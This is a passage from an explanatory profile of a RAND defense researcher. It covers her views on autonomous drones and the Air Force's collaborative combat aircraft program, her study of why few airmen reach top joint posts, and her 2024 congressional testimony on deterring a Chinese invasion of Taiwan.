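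She understood the US position to be that a human should stay "in the loop", taking part in the decision to attack. She said that leaving the human out would be better from a purely operational point of view, if the military could minimize or eliminate civilian harm and friendly fire. She repeated her older point about the speed of machines and added that speed matters more if the enemy uses them too. She said that Pentagon policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons but requires extra steps before anyone builds them, and she saw "great advantages" in building them. She called the policy question "very fraught" and said that military advantage did not override ethical concerns.

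Her condition is demanding, and she did not say how low the rate of mistakes would have to be or who would measure it. To meet it, she proposed building prototypes and flying them more often, but the military would need wider access to US airspace to do so.

Lee's interview does not appear to be sponsored. Breaking Defense grouped it with two other articles on drone autonomy and marked only those two "presented by", which usually indicates a sponsor.

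### What the Air Force has bought since

The collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) program has moved quickly. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril, a newer defense company, to build at least 150 of the drones by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the awards came months ahead of schedule. By September the service was planning for at least 500 CCAs by 2032, plus 500 other drones to replace the Reaper, Trevithick (2026) writes in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. The General Atomics model also launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay in a test, Singsit reported in December in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026).

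This is broadly what Lee and Gunzinger recommended. They wanted the Air Force to use drones for counterair missions first, in growing numbers, and to buy replaceable software separately from the aircraft. Their study did not necessarily cause any of this, since Air Force leaders already favored counterair drones when it came out. Blue's company has now won a large contract for the kind of aircraft that the center he helped fund had recommended, though it shares the work with a rival.

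The doubts about software have weakened because the Air Force now buys "mission autonomy" as a product. But Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the new drones semi-autonomous, whereas most of the workshop's designs required groups of drones that could coordinate without an operator.

The doubts about price have held up better. In 2023, Grieco and Bremer predicted that drones built to fly with crewed aircraft would not be attritable. Their later estimate of about $36 million for a CCA gives that prediction some support. It is also more than the $29 million that the workshop's engineers estimated for the airbase team's radar drone.

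Other RAND researchers have since argued for much cheaper drones. In their April 2026 paper, Osburg and colleagues argue that large numbers of simple, adaptable drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. Lee had also wanted large numbers of low-cost drones, but the prices are very different. A CCA costs roughly an eighth as much as the Air Force's planned F-47 fighter, while the drones that Osburg and colleagues have in mind would cost perhaps a hundredth as much as today's military systems, or less. Losing drones that cheap would matter much less, but they would still have to cover the distances that Lee described in 2023.

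## What has she worked on at RAND?

Lee's work at RAND has ranged well beyond drones. During her first period there, she led projects on how the Pentagon distributes its forces and how the Air Force prepares officers for high command. In March 2024, after returning to RAND, she told a congressional commission how she thought the United States should prepare for a war over Taiwan. She did not co-write the 2026 RAND drone paper by Osburg and colleagues.

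### Forces around the world

According to her USCC biography, Lee led several projects on global force management and joint officer development, and supported others on readiness and on command and control. Global force management is the process of deciding which units go where in the world, and for how long. It affects readiness, or how well prepared units are to fight, because a squadron that is always deployed has little time to train. Command and control covers who directs the forces and how orders and information reach them.

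Some of this work is not available to the general public. Lee (2024), in *Countering China's Military Strategy in the Indo-Pacific Region*, cites two such reports. *Infinite Game* (2023), on which she is the first of nine authors, covers managing the supply of military aircraft for the Indo-Pacific, a question of global force management. She also co-wrote *E Pluribus Victoria?* (2022), an assessment of multi-domain operations, in which forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace fight together. It covers how the Army and the Air Force developed a shared way of fighting the Soviet Union, a history she used again in 2024.

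### Why so few airmen reach the top joint posts

Her work on officers is easier to judge because RAND published a full report on it. In *Rare Birds*, Lee, Bennett and colleagues (2017) asked how often Air Force officers hold the most important joint posts, why they don't hold more of them, and what the service would have to give up to change that.

In a joint post, an officer commands or advises forces from more than one service. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made these posts much more powerful. It made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the president's principal military adviser and gave the combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a field such as transport, direct access to the secretary of defense. The service chiefs lost influence as a result. General David Goldfein, then the Air Force chief of staff, wanted to prepare more airmen for joint command, and the service's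 personnel directorate commissioned the study.

The team interviewed current and retired Air Force generals, retired Army and Navy leaders, and retired Pentagon civilians who had helped choose people for these jobs. The interviewees broadly agreed that the most important jobs are those that involve shaping strategy or running wars. The team then worked out how much of the time Air Force officers had held those jobs.

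| Post | Period | Air Force share of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 1986–2016 | 13% |
| Director of the Joint Staff | 2005–2016 | 23% |
| Joint Staff director of operations | 2005–2016 | 12% |
| Joint Staff director of strategy and policy | 2005–2016 | 8% |
| Joint Staff director of force structure and resources | 2005–2016 | 46% |
| All combatant commands | 1986–2016 | 24% |
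| Regional combatant commands | 1986–2016 | About 10% |
| Selected joint task forces | Since 2005 | About 5% |

An equal split of combatant command leadership among the four services would give each 25 percent. The Air Force came close to that across all the commands but had a much smaller share of the regional ones. It had never led Central Command, which covers the Middle East, or Pacific Command. Two retired generals told the team that the Pacific may be mostly water but is "100-percent air".

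Some of these percentages rest on very few people. The Air Force's 13 percent share of the chairmanship comes from one man, Richard Myers, who served from 2001 to 2005. Four more years under another airman would have put the service above an equal share. The result also depends on which jobs count as important, since the Air Force did well in the force structure post, which interviewees ranked a little lower. But people from outside the service shared that ranking, so it didn't just reflect Air Force discontent over lost jobs.

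Lee and her colleagues emphasize culture more than any other explanation, as in her thesis on the Predator, which the report cites. Above two stars, the Air Force holds no formal promotion boards and writes no performance reports, so senior officers can favor people with careers like their own, which the report calls "ducks picking ducks". In 2016, 25 of the 37 Air Force generals promoted were pilots. Interviewees thought the service groomed its best people for its own top jobs, and a retired Army general described its attitude as "you and your plane before it's you and your people".

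Many of the people explaining why airmen weren't chosen had helped make those choices, and they did not all agree. One retired admiral said the Air Force's bench "seemed thin", while two others thought its candidates were generally good. Some obstacles would have remained even with better candidates. The Navy had long held Pacific Command with help from allies in Congress, and the retired Army general admitted that soldiers would resist serving under an airman. Army corps and divisions can also become the headquarters of a joint task force, a temporary command for one mission, more readily than Air Force units can.

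The evidence on experience is more concrete but old. An earlier RAND study found that only four of the 16 officers selected for brigadier general in 2007 had served on the Joint Staff. Lee and her co-authors said someone would need to check whether this was still true.

Lee and her colleagues advise the Air Force to decide first whether to compete for these posts at all. If it does, they recommend that it choose the posts it wants most, pick a limited group of officers to prepare for them, and draw up a succession plan. They say these officers should get joint assignments as early as the rank of major or lieutenant colonel, even if that means skipping a command within the Air Force. They suggest the service might also place promising junior officers under rising leaders from other services.

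The authors were unusually frank about the drawbacks. The Air Force might spend years preparing somebody for Central Command only to find that the region no longer mattered much, or that the job went to another service for political reasons. If it did win that command, it might lose another, such as Transportation Command, because the people who make the selections try to balance the services. The authors didn't say whether the reforms were worth it. That was sensible, since they had only the opinions of people who thought the country fares worse when airmen are missing from these jobs, and no evidence that it does.

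### The program she now directs

Besides research on drones and the defense industry, RAND lists studies by the Acquisition and Technology Policy Program on how to help airbases withstand attack, bring artificial intelligence into military operations and weapons, and get new equipment into service faster without raising its cost or making it worse. The program also reviews whole groups of weapons. Its projects combine engineers, force planners and acquisition specialists because a purchase can fail if the technology doesn't work, the weapon is of little use in a war, or the military can't afford to keep it running.

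RAND's description of the program doesn't list the director's duties. The acknowledgment to her in the Pentagon study suggests that she oversaw that work but may not have done the research, so the program's findings may not be her own views.

### Her case to the China commission

On 21 March 2024, Lee testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The hearing's co-chair, Reva Price, gave its subject as the "counter-intervention capabilities" of China's military, meaning its ability to keep US forces out of a war in the region (Price, *Opening Statement of Vice Chair Reva Price*, 2024). Lee spoke on the second of three panels, which was about how to respond (agenda in U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *China's Evolving Counter Intervention Capabilities and Implications for the United States*, 2024). She said that her opinions were hers alone, but she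 took much of her proposed strategy from earlier RAND research, especially *Inflection Point* (2023), by David Ochmanek and colleagues.

Lee argued that the Pentagon still relied largely on the plan that had worked against Iraq in 1991, which was to ship an overwhelming force across the world and then win decisively. The buildup against Iraq took five months. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan might come with days or weeks of warning, and much of the US force would have to travel more than 4,000 miles from the West Coast, while China's would only have to cross the strait. Chinese missiles would keep aircraft carriers at a distance and hit the bases that fighters need.

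Her evidence came mostly from wargames. She said that for about a decade, games of a Chinese invasion had typically ended badly for the United States. In one, US forces stopped the first landing but ran out of munitions, and the war dragged on until it went nuclear. Lee acknowledged the old approach might have some success if Taiwan fought hard, Japan allowed the use of its bases and Chinese forces performed poorly, but called those assumptions optimistic.

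She also said that a planning scenario does not have to predict the future, as long as it is credible, difficult and important. That is a reasonable standard, but if planners choose a scenario partly because it is difficult, repeated defeats are better evidence of where US forces are weak than of how likely they are to lose.

Lee called for a strategy of denial, which is broader than the air denial she had criticized a year earlier. Like the "blunt and hold" strategy she had preferred then, it centers on sinking the invasion fleet. Bombers would fire long-range missiles, and when those ran out, stealth bombers would move closer and drop guided bombs. Submarines would also attack, and Taiwan would use its own short-range missiles and drones.

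About 1,000 missiles might destroy the fleet if most of them went to the right ships, but those ships would be hard to find among hundreds of civilian vessels in the strait. One possible solution, which Lee took from the RAND report, was a grid of hundreds of cheap, autonomous drones that would locate targets and pass the information to bombers and other attackers. Lee noted that an unarmed drone might find a ship but have no way to attack it, and that the money spent on drones could have bought more missiles.

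She was more cautious about escalation than she had been in the workshop plans she published at the Mitchell Institute, two of which included attacks on the Chinese mainland. She now expected the risk of nuclear war to put some targets off limits, such as command centers and long-range radars. This was close to the objection Bremer and Grieco had made to her in 2023. Her plan avoided "major mainland attacks" but still included strikes on air defenses along China's coast once US forces had stopped the invasion. She did not explain how Chinese leaders would know that those strikes were limited.

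Lee also doubted that stopping the fleet would end the war. If China kept fighting, the United States might attack Chinese ships and bases elsewhere or blockade China's trade from the Indian Ocean. That would require more ships than the United States could build quickly, so she suggested working with Japanese and South Korean shipbuilders.

### What she asked for

Lee thought the Pentagon had been slow to change because it had no agreed account of how it would win. She also blamed rigid budgeting and the military services, whose cultures led them to resist weapons they didn't like, and cited the Predator as "a classic example". In her view, the Pentagon therefore spent too much on a few very advanced weapons and too little on large numbers of cheap ones.

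Her main example was the F-22 stealth fighter, at about $350 million each. The Air Force bought fewer than 200, and only about 100 would be available for a war in the Pacific, enough to keep about 30 over the battle at any time. The example is fair, but the price is high partly because the fleet is small. The price presumably includes development costs, so cutting the order spread them over fewer aircraft.

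She recommended a new operating concept for the Pentagon, as explicit as AirLand Battle, the doctrine the Army and the Air Force developed for fighting the Soviet Union in the 1980s. She claimed that Soviet generals had found AirLand Battle more ominous than the strategic change nuclear weapons brought. In support, she quotes a milder passage from a 1985 RAND study, according to which Soviet planners expected these methods to "have major implications for the conduct of war".

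Lee advised Congress to let the Pentagon start programs and increase production, under certain conditions, even when lawmakers haven't passed a budget on time. In that situation, they keep the government running with a continuing resolution, which holds spending at the previous year's level and often prevents both. Lee was endorsing a proposal from a commission on defense budgeting that Congress had set up. The proposal would fix only part of the problem she described, because it would not by itself provide the multiyear contracts that she had said manufacturers need before they can build weapons in quantity.

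She asked the Pentagon and Congress together to base their purchases on how soon a war seemed likely. If war might come soon, they should protect airbases and buy and modify drones that already fly. With more time, they could invest in autonomous vehicles and large constellations of small satellites. This order fits the doubts about software raised at her 2022 workshop, but it means that the drone grid, which depends on autonomy, might not be ready for an early war.

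The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission returned to the subject that November in a chapter of its annual report. The chapter, *China's Evolving Counter-Intervention Capabilities* (2024), raises questions about how the United States should adapt its force posture, capabilities and defense industry. Lee had addressed all three, but she was one of nine witnesses, so the overlap is not evidence that she influenced the chapter.
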